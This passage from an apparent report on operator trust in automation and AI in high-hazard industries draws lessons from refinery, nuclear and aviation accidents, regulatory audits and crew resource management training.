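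Other evidence was available, though most of it was hard to use. At a feed rate of about 20,000 barrels a day, about 2,500 barrels must have gone into the tower in three hours. An operator who compared this with the flow out would have seen that something was badly wrong. But the screen that showed the product leaving the unit did not show the liquid going in. The outgoing flow meter was also faulty and displayed about 4,100 barrels a day although the valve was shut. A glass gauge for checking the tower's level by eye had been too dirty to read for years. When the pressure rose at 12.41, the crew blamed overheating, which had happened in earlier startups.

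The operator became worried about the lack of flow out of the tower and opened the valve in stages. Liquid finally began to leave at 12.59. The hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the contents of the tower heated up faster and expanded. At 1.14 liquid spilled over the top into a pipe and reached an old vent stack, which released it into the open air. The vapour caught fire at 1.20, most likely from an idling pickup truck.

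Workers had reported before the startup that the level instrument and the glass gauge needed repair. Supervisors decided there wasn't enough time to repair the instrument and planned to do it later. When technicians began to test the critical alarms, a supervisor told them there was no time for that either, then initialled the startup procedure to record the tests as complete. Anyone who relied on the paperwork would have had more confidence in the instruments than the people who had worked on them did.

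The operator had little help. The night shift's log entry about the tower was one vague line, and the only day supervisor who had experience with the unit left at 10.47 for a family emergency. The CSB found that operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. BP had cut the refinery's central training staff from 28 to eight and had set targets to cut budgets by 25 per cent in 1999 and again in 2005.

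BP's managers also judged the refinery's safety largely by a misleading measure, its very low rate of personal injuries. This rate reflects accidents such as falls but is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety culture at its five US refineries. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP's reliance on injury rates had impaired its view of the more serious risks, and that serious departures from safe practice had been tolerated at all five refineries. The panel did not try to establish the causes of the explosion, but its findings on the other four sites are evidence about BP's culture and suggest that the habits at Texas City were not limited to one crew.

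### What carries over to AI

In each case, someone had noticed a problem. The terminal operator at Sarnia suspected a leak, AEP knew that a line had failed, and workers at Texas City had reported the faulty instrument. Their concerns made no difference because they had no authority to stop the work, or because the person with that authority had already settled on a harmless explanation. Automation bias may have contributed at FirstEnergy and Texas City, where staff relied on a blank alarm screen or a false reading. But making individual operators more suspicious would have achieved little at Marshall, where the operator was suspicious and said so. The same limit applies to making operators more suspicious of AI.

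The harmless explanations were also based on experience. Vapour bubbles did cause leak alarms, levels did fall during startups, and a screen with no alarms usually did mean the grid was running normally. An engineer's good experience with an AI model is the same kind of evidence.

The physical faults are a poorer guide to how AI fails. At Texas City, technicians could take the level instrument to a workshop and test it, and FirstEnergy and its supplier worked out how to restart the alarm software within hours of the blackout. A learned model can give a wrong output without any such fault, and the kind of monitor FirstEnergy needed, which checks whether software is running, wouldn't detect the error.

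AI could also repeat a control room's past mistakes. Suppose a pipeline company trains a model to sort real leak alarms from false ones, using its staff's past verdicts. If the staff sometimes recorded small leaks as column separation, the model will learn to do the same. The company would have to check the verdicts against what was later found in the ground before training the model on them.

These cases can't show how often trust in automated information goes wrong, because investigators usually don't write about the times an operator doubted a gauge and prevented a disaster. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the clues look more obvious than they were at the time. Their investigations are useful because they show how several ordinary weaknesses can combine to cause a disaster.

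### What Norwegian auditors found

An audit can find such weaknesses before anything goes wrong. In recent years, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) has paid particular attention to automated drilling, in which software does some of the work that drillers used to control by hand. These systems can make drilling more consistent and analyse more information than a crew can, but Havtil (2026) observes that companies often introduce them without adapting how people work.

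From 10 to 12 December 2025, Havtil audited how Vår Energi, a Norwegian oil and gas company, assessed the risks of automated drilling, qualified the technology (showed that it was fit for its intended use) and put it into service. It found three breaches of the regulations, in the company's qualification of technology, its analyses and its handling of departures from requirements. Havtil judged the breaches serious both individually and together, and issued an order on 5 February 2026.

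The order requires Vår Energi to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using automated drilling technologies. The criteria must reflect the conditions in which the company will use the technology, and the qualification must show that the technology can meet safety requirements in those conditions. Vår Energi had two weeks to present a binding plan, and it must meet the requirement for criteria before it starts using the systems.

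The wording covers automated drilling in general and does not single out AI. But the demand for realistic test conditions is especially relevant to a learned model, which may pass tests that resemble its training data but perform poorly in a well that doesn't. Supervisors at Texas City could postpone a repair until after the startup, but Vår Energi can't postpone the qualification in the same way, because Havtil has made it a condition of using the systems. An order can't guarantee good tests, though, and a company under pressure to start drilling may still be tempted to treat them as a formality.

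Equinor has invested heavily in AI but has had trouble with more basic equipment. The trade magazine Offshore reports that Havtil found five breaches in an audit of the onshore control room for Equinor's Valemon field. Equinor was not adequately monitoring the control room's alarm systems, had shortcomings in how it monitored safety functions, and had failed to update the interface operators use to see and control the process. Havtil asked the company to explain how it would deal with the breaches. FirstEnergy's blackout also began with an alarm system that nobody was checking, and operators need reliable alarms and displays to judge an AI system's advice. The Valemon audit was not about AI or drilling, and nothing in it suggests that the field was close to an accident.

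### Relying on a person to step in

Havtil has also reported, as a general finding, that many companies rely on people being constantly present to monitor an AI system and intervene if it fails. The finding comes from *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, a 2025 interview with Havtil's principal engineer Elisabeth Lootz. Lootz objects that companies design their systems without making enough use of the research on how badly people monitor automation.

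She attributes part of the problem to developers who come from other industries and know little about major accidents or offshore work. Companies also tend to assess each AI system separately, without considering how it will work alongside other systems and teams. Havtil does not say how many companies it examined or what share of them made this assumption, so "many" is a regulator's impression. But its staff inspect these companies for a living, and the companies have an obvious reason to make the assumption, because employing a human monitor costs less than redesigning the system to fail safely.

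The danger is greatest when the AI system acts by itself. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, Bergh's presentation for Havtil, describes a hypothetical system that detects a kick and responds with a series of commands. A kick is an unwanted flow of gas or liquid into a well from the surrounding rock that can cause a blowout if the crew doesn't control it. Because the training data contain too few unusual cases, the system fails to recognise one combination of readings as a kick and does nothing. The crew would then have to notice what the system had missed. At Marshall, three shifts of people had more than 17 hours, several leak alarms and full authority to keep the pipeline shut, and they still did not recognise the rupture. A drilling crew facing a kick would have much less time and perhaps no alarm.

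Lootz said in 2025 that companies had not reported any AI-related incidents to Havtil and that Havtil had not investigated any. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, because the industry had no criteria for reporting them. If a model had wrongly classified a leak alarm as column separation, the company might well have recorded a corrosion failure and an oil spill without mentioning the model. Lootz's statement also covers only the Norwegian petroleum industry, up to 2025.

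## What has nuclear power learned about getting staff to question?

The nuclear industry has been trying to teach its staff to question their instruments since 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misread an indicator light. It has since written down what it expects of workers and built reviews and inspections around those expectations, but at one plant these measures were all in place and still failed.

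### From a lamp to a list of traits

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A lamp on the control panel went out because the control system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had actually closed.

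Other readings pointed to the leak. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the operators were used to that because they believed a valve had been leaking slightly for some time. The water level in the tank that controls the system's pressure looked high, so they thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. A supervisor who had recently arrived took a fresh look, and the crew closed a backup valve at 6.22 a.m. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

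Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. Its operators had also cut back the emergency cooling, but they recognised the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer warned his colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the industry to stop assuming its plants were safe enough and to keep questioning whether they were. By the end of 1979, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate plants and pass on such lessons.

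The term "safety culture" came into use after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test for which staff had disabled several safety systems. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the term in its report on the accident that year. In 1991 the group published INSAG-4, which was devoted to safety culture. INSAG-4 called for a questioning attitude, the habit of checking assumptions and stopping when something is unclear. Before starting a task, workers were to ask whether they understood it, whether anything about it was unusual and what could go wrong.

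The NRC's 2011 policy statement lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including a questioning attitude, leaders who show by their decisions that safety comes first, and an environment where people feel free to raise concerns. INPO's 2012 list has ten because it treats decision-making as a separate trait.

### What a worker does differently with an AI output

Suppose a nuclear plant has a model that rates the condition of its pumps. The model rates a backup cooling pump as healthy, and a planner proposes postponing the pump's overhaul by six months.

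An engineer with a questioning attitude would first ask what the rating is based on. At Three Mile Island, the lamp showed the command sent to the valve, but the operators thought it showed the valve's position. The model's rating is evidence that this pump's readings resemble those of pumps that kept running. A backup pump is off most of the time, which gives the sensors little to measure, so the engineer would find out whether the training data included backup pumps. She would also check something the model doesn't use, such as an oil sample. If she couldn't find out what the rating was based on, she would keep the overhaul on its original date.

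Leaving the date alone is an example of conservative decision-making. INPO expects people to show that an action is safe before they take it, rather than proceed until someone shows it is unsafe. At Marshall, the control room restarted the pipeline because nobody had proved there was a leak. Under INPO's rule, the evidence the engineer needs depends on the action the model recommends. She could order an extra inspection on little evidence, since a mistake would waste a few hours. To drop a precaution, she would need support from something other than the model.

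The rule is harder to apply on a power grid. A reactor crew in doubt can usually shut the reactor down, but a grid operator has no equivalent, because disconnecting customers is the harm she is trying to avoid. Her closest option is to keep more generation in reserve when she distrusts a forecast.

Workers also need to be able to object without being punished. US law forbids nuclear companies to retaliate against employees for raising safety concerns. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, the agency issued a separate policy on the subject in 1996, after workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut faced retaliation for whistleblowing. Learned models make it harder to justify an objection. An engineer who thinks a valve is leaking can point to a puddle, but one who thinks a model's rating is wrong may have only a feeling based on twenty years of working with pumps. If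 her manager asks her to prove the model wrong, she will probably drop the matter. The manager has to accept the feeling as enough reason for a second look, and can't hold it against her if the model turns out to be right.

Peer reviewers can notice oddities that a plant's own staff have got used to, as the operators at Three Mile Island had with a hot pipe. INPO's evaluation teams include staff from other companies' plants, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded after Chernobyl, organises similar visits between countries. A visiting engineer could ask the pump team about the last rating they rejected. If nobody can remember one, the model may be excellent, or the team may not be checking it. The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), its procedure for inspecting how plants find and fix problems, similarly warns inspectors that when part of an organisation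 reports no problems, it may be failing to recognise them.

Independent oversight comes from people who do not answer to the plant's managers. The NRC stations two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They can't examine an AI output that nobody recorded, so the engineer who accepts the AI's rating of the pump has to write down the rating, the model version and her reasons for agreeing. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that the agency needs to understand what a company's AI does and how it could fail, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

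### Davis-Besse: the apparatus without the habit

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which the plant adds to its cooling water, had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

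The plant had a programme for finding and correcting problems, a procedure for dealing with boric acid, resident NRC inspectors, and visits from INPO. It also had plenty of warning. Staff had to change the filters in its radiation monitors every day or two instead of monthly because rust-coloured particles kept clogging them. Boric acid kept coating the air coolers. During a shutdown in 2000, staff photographed rust-red deposits on the lid. But joints above the lid had leaked before, which gave staff a familiar and less serious explanation for the acid, and they treated much of it as a cleaning problem.

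In 2001 the NRC asked plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracked nozzles by the end of the year. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, argued for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. FirstEnergy's own analysis of the corrosion found that management had focused on production and had done the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator. Davis-Besse was still shut for repairs when FirstEnergy's alarm software failed in the 2003 blackout.

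People at Davis-Besse had the evidence from the filters, the coolers and the photographs, and repeatedly chose the explanation that let the plant keep running. An AI model that linked the three might have flagged corrosion sooner, but managers with the same priorities could have explained away its warning too.

The NRC had also failed to see the problem. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Between 2002 and 2006, the NRC revised its inspections to better detect a weak safety culture.

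### Is "safety culture" an explanation or an excuse?

The sociologist Susan Silbey criticised the whole idea of safety culture in *Taming Prometheus* (2009), arguing that talk of it tends to reduce accidents to individual attitudes and leave out power and conflicting interests. Companies then try to correct the attitudes of the people lowest in the hierarchy and leave alone those who set the budgets. At Texas City, for example, a campaign to make operators more questioning would not have repaired the level instrument or expanded the training department beyond eight people.

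The history of Chernobyl also supports her. In 1986 the IAEA's advisory group blamed the accident mainly on operators who broke the rules. The term "safety culture" had already been in use for six years when the group published a revised account in 1992. This account gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including dangerous properties that nobody had properly explained to the operators.

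Charles Perrow, another sociologist, raised a different objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), with Three Mile Island as his main example. Some systems are so complex that small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly linked that each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that such systems will have serious accidents from time to time, however careful the staff are. He also thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. An AI model that adjusts equipment by itself can make matters worse in the same way.

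Silbey's criticism applies more to how companies use the concept than to the concept itself. At Davis-Besse, the diagnosis of a poor culture was a criticism of management, and the NRC's traits include leaders' decisions. The charge of vagueness is weaker when an inspector looks at particular acts, such as a supervisor initialling tests that nobody has done. Whether surveys of culture predict a plant's performance is a separate question. Perrow's argument is harder to answer. The leak at Three Mile Island ended when someone took a fresh look, but most of the damage resulted from the two hours before that, and in a faster accident nobody would have had time for a fresh look. His argument is a good reason to keep AI away from fast, tightly linked processes, whatever the culture.

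The American safety record doesn't settle the dispute. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, Michael King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, reports that events which could have led towards core damage have fallen by about 60 per cent in 25 years. He credits modified plants, better maintenance, backup equipment and the removal of parts whose failure alone could cause trouble. He doesn't mention safety culture among these causes, though he doesn't claim that the list is complete.

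### Does the American policy still stand?

The NRC's policy survived the changes of 2025 and 2026, but the inspections that support it have shrunk. The agency's *Commission Policy Statements* list, last reviewed on 27 August 2026, still includes the 2011 statement on safety culture and the 1996 statement on retaliation. The inspection procedure that took effect on 1 September 2026 still requires inspectors to confirm that staff can raise safety concerns freely. However, the 2011 statement has always set an expectation, and a company does not break the law merely by having a poor safety culture.

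Pressure for change came from the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and a May 2025 executive order that directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. On 25 March 2026, the NRC's commissioners voted to scale back its inspection programme. The agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the reduction in routine inspection hours at 38 per cent, including the 2025 cuts and others proposed for security inspections. Inspectors will also document fewer findings of very low significance, although companies must still correct every breach.

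The procedure for checking how plants find and fix their own problems matters most for getting staff to question. Its new version differs considerably from the NRC's 2023 version.

| Inspection | From January 2024 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team inspection | Every two years, about 250 hours | Every three years, 64–81 hours |
| In-depth follow-up of selected problems | At least four a year, 71–77 hours | At least seven a year, 90–110 hours |
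| Review of trends | Twice a year, about 20 hours | Twice a year, 20–24 hours |

The team inspection now averages between 21 and 27 hours a year, down from about 125, though the extra follow-ups make up for part of this. King's staff had proposed ending the separate team inspection. Inspections of this kind had produced 972 findings in ten years, and the team inspection had found none of the 12 that ranked above the lowest level of significance. That is a fair argument about faulty equipment. But under NRC guidance from 2024, the team also had to report on whether staff felt free to raise concerns. A count of serious findings is a poor measure of that work, because a plant where people have stopped speaking up may produce few findings until something breaks.

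The NRC justifies the wider cuts by the industry's good record. A good record was also its reason for asking fewer questions at Davis-Besse, although the record is now much longer and covers the whole fleet, and the resident inspectors remain. Still, the agency will be less able to notice if it is wrong. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the commissioners' instruction to retrain regional inspectors as resources shift "from oversight to licensing". Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

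The agency is also changing how it handles doubts among its own staff. King's paper records a formal disagreement about the new treatment of minor findings, but the NRC has not published it. In March 2026, the agency revised its process for such disagreements to resolve them much faster (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). The NRC says this won't compromise safety. Quick answers may well encourage people to speak up, but they could also leave less time to find out whether those people are right.

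### Documents first, controls later

American nuclear companies are introducing AI mainly to search documents. On 18 August 2026, the start-up Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies, including INPO, announced that the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available to plants across the country. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two tools. One answers questions using regulations, industry standards and technical reports. The other searches records of past events by meaning, so an engineer can find a relevant one even if its author used different words. Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, took part in a six-month pilot. With both tools, a person decides what to do with the results.

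The second tool addresses a problem that contributed to Three Mile Island. If an engineer there had been able to search for stuck relief valves, they might have found the earlier event at Davis-Besse. But this would have worked only if someone had already put the manufacturer's warning into the records and someone at the plant had searched for it.

AI can affect safety decisions even when it has no access to the controls. An engineer planning a repair will make an omission error if the assistant leaves out the one event that matters. She can guard against this by opening the original records instead of relying on a summary, and by searching a second way before concluding that something has never happened. Atomic Canyon also plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later in 2026, which would bring AI closer to diagnosing faulty equipment.

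According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, the three bodies, including INPO, helped develop and validate NIVA. Their knowledge probably improved the tool. But INPO also sends the peer reviewers who should ask whether a plant relies on it too much, and reviewers who use NIVA at their own plants may share its blind spots. The NRC's culture policy may not solve this problem, because it covers vendors and suppliers of safety-related components, which probably doesn't include a document search service.

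Regulators have based their scrutiny of AI more on risk than on the type of task. In 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles under which the scrutiny of an AI system depends on how serious its failure would be and how much it does without a person. A search tool would therefore deserve more scrutiny when used to plan work on a safety valve than when used to plan a canteen refit. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that the project's participants thought being able to explain an AI system's output was not enough where the safety consequences were higher.

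The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a technical report from September 2025, is mostly about helping AI move from research into working plants. It lists the industry's historical safety culture among the factors that will affect this move, along with data, the business case and the readiness of regulators. The report offers expert advice and does not represent a consensus of the IAEA's member states. According to *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), safe operation grew out of decades of trial and error, shared information and training, and nobody yet understands well how AI will affect these practices.

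Some people in government want to use AI for much more than document searches. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has objected to US Department of Energy slides that she says describe eliminating human intervention in power plants. Her comments appear in the institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*. The slides do not authorise any plant to run this way, and the tools now on sale to plants are far more modest.

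### When the paperwork is the safety work

Khlaaf also thinks the industry is wrong to treat documents as the safe place to begin using AI. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) examines the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to draft documents for nuclear licence applications. Companies promote this as a way to save time, with engineers reviewing and refining the drafts. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the purpose of licensing is to reason about the plant's safety, compare possible designs and explain why the chosen one is safe. A company that generates the text may complete the documents without understanding why its design is safe.

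An engineer who has to explain in writing why a cooling system would survive the loss of one pump may discover that both pumps draw power from the same cabinet. If a language model trained on earlier applications drafts the explanation instead, it could produce a fluent paragraph about independent pumps, because most earlier applications contained one. She might still catch the mistake in review, but she would have to doubt a paragraph that looks like those she has approved before.

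Guerra and Khlaaf give their warning as supporters of nuclear power. In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Sofia Guerra attributes the industry's safety to time spent on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls for a federal ban on generative AI in permitting, citing the models' errors and the damage that even a small one could do.

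The argument about understanding is a weak reason to ban all such use, because much of a licence application is repetitive and an engineer learns little from reformatting a table or searching for an old test report. The argument is strong for the passages that explain why the plant is safe. An engineer who writes those passages herself and uses an assistant to find the evidence keeps most of the understanding. If she starts from a finished draft, she has to notice what is missing, and Skitka's students were poor at noticing what their aid had left out.

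## What has aviation learned about crews and automation?

The nuclear industry asks each worker to question what an instrument shows, while airlines began by training whole crews to raise doubts and respond to them. They did so after several accidents in the 1970s in which someone in the cockpit had seen the danger but hadn't got the captain to act on it. Airlines later had to apply that training in cockpits where computers did much of the flying.

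### Speaking up to a captain

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, and 583 people died. The captain of the KLM aircraft had begun his take-off without clearance. His first officer had stopped him from doing so less than a minute before, but this time he did not object. As the aircraft gathered speed, the flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am 747 was clear of the runway. The captain said it was, and the flight engineer did not ask again. The captain was one of KLM's most senior instructors and had tested the first officer on the 747 about two months earlier.

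In December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing gear fault. The flight engineer warned that another fifteen minutes would leave them very low on fuel. The captain went on preparing for an emergency landing until the engines stopped, and the aircraft crashed in a suburb, killing ten people. The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel. It also found that his colleagues either hadn't understood how urgent the fuel shortage was or hadn't made that clear to him.

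Psychologists call the difference in standing between members of a crew the authority gradient. Where it is steep, junior members hint at problems or keep quiet, and a busy captain can easily miss a hint. NASA held a workshop on this in 1979, and *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes that workshop as the origin of crew resource management (CRM). CRM is training in skills other than handling the aircraft, such as communication, teamwork and decision-making. Early courses took place mostly in classrooms and tried to change how individual captains behaved. Later courses trained the crew as a team, and since the early 2000s the training has concentrated on spotting threats before they cause errors. The law now requires CRM training for pilots and cabin crew.

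Some of aviation's techniques are simple enough to use in any control room. One pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments and the first pilot's actions. They say what they intend to do before they do it, so the monitoring pilot can compare that with what the aircraft then does. They also cross-check settings. For example, when one pilot sets a new altitude, the other reads it from the display and confirms it.

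Graded assertion gives a junior crew member a series of steps for raising a concern. On United 173, the first officer could have begun by asking how much fuel the captain wanted left at landing. If that had no effect, he could have said that the tanks would be empty in fifteen minutes, and then that they had to turn towards the airport now. As a last resort, he could have taken control. An agreed sequence makes it easier for a junior crew member to go beyond the first hint. It also helps the captain, who knows that a colleague at the third step is seriously concerned.

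### Did the training work?

*Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 published accounts of CRM training at four levels: whether trainees liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently, and whether the organisation benefited. There was less evidence at each successive level.

*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations and found that trainees rated the training at about 4 out of 5. The training had large effects on their attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. Many papers lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect, so O'Connor and colleagues asked researchers to report their results more rigorously. Evaluators often observe behaviour in a simulator, where crews know they are being assessed, so the effect on an ordinary flight may be smaller.

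The training's effect on accidents is much less certain. O'Connor, Jones and McCauley (2012) found that US naval aviators valued the training and generally knew its content. But they found no good evidence in the mishap rate between 1997 and 2007 that the training was reducing mishaps. Pollitt and colleagues cite two large reviews, covering aviation and other fields, that also could not establish an effect on the safety of organisations.

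This may be because accidents are rare. Suppose an airline makes 200,000 flights a year and averages one fatal accident every two million flights, or one every ten years. If CRM halves the risk, the average becomes one every twenty years. The airline would have about a 37 per cent chance of a decade without a fatal accident before the training and 61 per cent after it, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the training worked. Combining data from many airlines would help, but they also bought better aircraft and warning systems over the same decades, which makes the effect of CRM hard to isolate.

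Poor training may be another reason. Pollitt and colleagues, who include serving captains and CRM trainers, report complaints that many courses have become a formality, with recycled slides or an online module that each pilot completes alone. A pilot can't practise interrupting a captain that way. Their paper is a review and position statement without a systematic literature search, but it is a useful warning to any energy company that plans to teach scepticism about AI by e-learning. The evidence justifies borrowing CRM's techniques, but not removing an independent safety device because staff have taken the course.

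### How disputing a machine differs

People can evidently defer to a machine without being intimidated, even though it can't take offence or damage a junior engineer's career. Skitka's students had no captain to fear, but they still followed most of their aid's wrong instructions. Assertiveness training would have done little for a student who never looked at the other gauges, but cross-checking would have made her look at them.

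An engineer may still be afraid to reject a model's output, because doing so could mean contradicting the manager who bought the model or the colleague who maintains it. In the Marshall spill, the terminal operator deferred to an analyst, not to the software. Crew resource management (CRM) applies almost unchanged to conversations like these.

Speaking up works less well with a model than with a captain. If the first officer on United 173 had asked why they were still circling, the captain's answer might have shown that he had lost track of the fuel. A model that rates a compressor as healthy can't reveal an oversight this way. An explanation tool such as SHAP covers only the model's inputs, so it can't point to a strange noise that only a technician heard. The engineer also can't change the model's rating by repeating her concern more firmly. She has to find other evidence, convince someone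 who can stop the compressor, or stop it herself.

A chatbot can give reasons for its answer and may change it when a user objects, but its agreement is much weaker evidence than a captain's that the objection is right. It may change a correct answer when the user is wrong, and its reasons may not reflect how it produced the answer.

Graded assertion still works if the engineer directs it at people. She could ask a colleague whether the compressor sounds right to him, tell the shift supervisor that she doesn't trust the rating and why, and then ask for a shutdown. The last step would be to stop the compressor herself, as a first officer would take control of the aircraft, but she can do this only if the company lets her act without the supervisor's consent.

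### Air France 447: when the automation hands over

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its speed sensors for less than a minute. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped providing the protection that normally keeps an Airbus from stalling. (A stalled aircraft has its nose too high relative to the airflow, and its wings no longer produce enough lift.)

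The aircraft could have kept flying safely at its usual nose angle and engine power until the readings came back. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and couldn't work out what was happening. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea.

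The design of the stall warning made things worse. When the measured speed was very low, the software treated the readings as invalid and silenced the warning, although the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. A pilot who took silence to mean safety would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. FirstEnergy's operators also took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong in 2003, but they had hours to discover their error.

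Bainbridge had warned about this kind of handover 26 years earlier. The French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings, so they had never learned some of the skills they needed.

Crew resource management (CRM) didn't prevent the crash either. The co-pilot didn't say he was holding the nose up until less than a minute before impact, and his colleague couldn't feel it because the two pilots' control sticks aren't linked. Even a crew that communicates well needs at least one person who understands what the automation is doing.

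### The 737 MAX: what the designer kept from pilots

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the airflow. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until it crashed off Indonesia. The same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people in total.

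Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the first crash. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) recounts that Boeing marketed the MAX as an update that would need little extra pilot training. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines 1 million dollars per aircraft if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training, so being honest with the FAA about MCAS could have been very expensive.

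People inside Boeing had seen parts of the danger. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In 2012, a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that a pilot would react within four seconds. As at Marshall and Texas City, what employees knew didn't change the decision, although at Boeing the decision was about a design and the people at risk worked for other companies.

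The closest parallel to AI is Boeing's assumption that pilots would counter an MCAS malfunction. The company's tests had not reproduced the confusion of a real failure, in which one bad sensor sets off several alerts at once. The NTSB later issued recommendations on such assumptions and on how crews respond to multiple alerts, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. Havtil found a similar reliance on human intervention among Norwegian companies using AI. An energy company that makes the same assumption should test it with ordinary operators in a realistic failure, including the accompanying alarms.

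Boeing initially drew attention to the crews, as companies often do after an accident involving automation. It pointed to an existing procedure that would have switched off the motor MCAS used, and its chief executive said after the second crash that the pilots hadn't followed the procedures completely. The Ethiopian crew did switch the motor off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand, and they switched the motor on again.

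By then Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, so a written notice was evidently not enough. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that an honest disclosure to the FAA would have led to training that prevented both crashes. He is an advocate, and no one can be sure how crews with that training would have coped, but simulator practice would have given them a much better chance than a bulletin did.

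### What happened to Boeing

The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. The US Justice Department charged the company in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS, but agreed not to prosecute if Boeing met certain conditions. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department offered a new agreement that didn't require a guilty plea, and O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed the law gave him no power to refuse. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026.

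The new deal required Boeing to pay a fine of 243.6 million dollars, put 444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families and spend 455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Each victim's estate gets an equal share of the fund, nearly 1.3 million dollars, and AVweb reports that payments were about to start. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) quotes O'Connor's view that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Prosecutors charged only one individual over MCAS, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot for the 737, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

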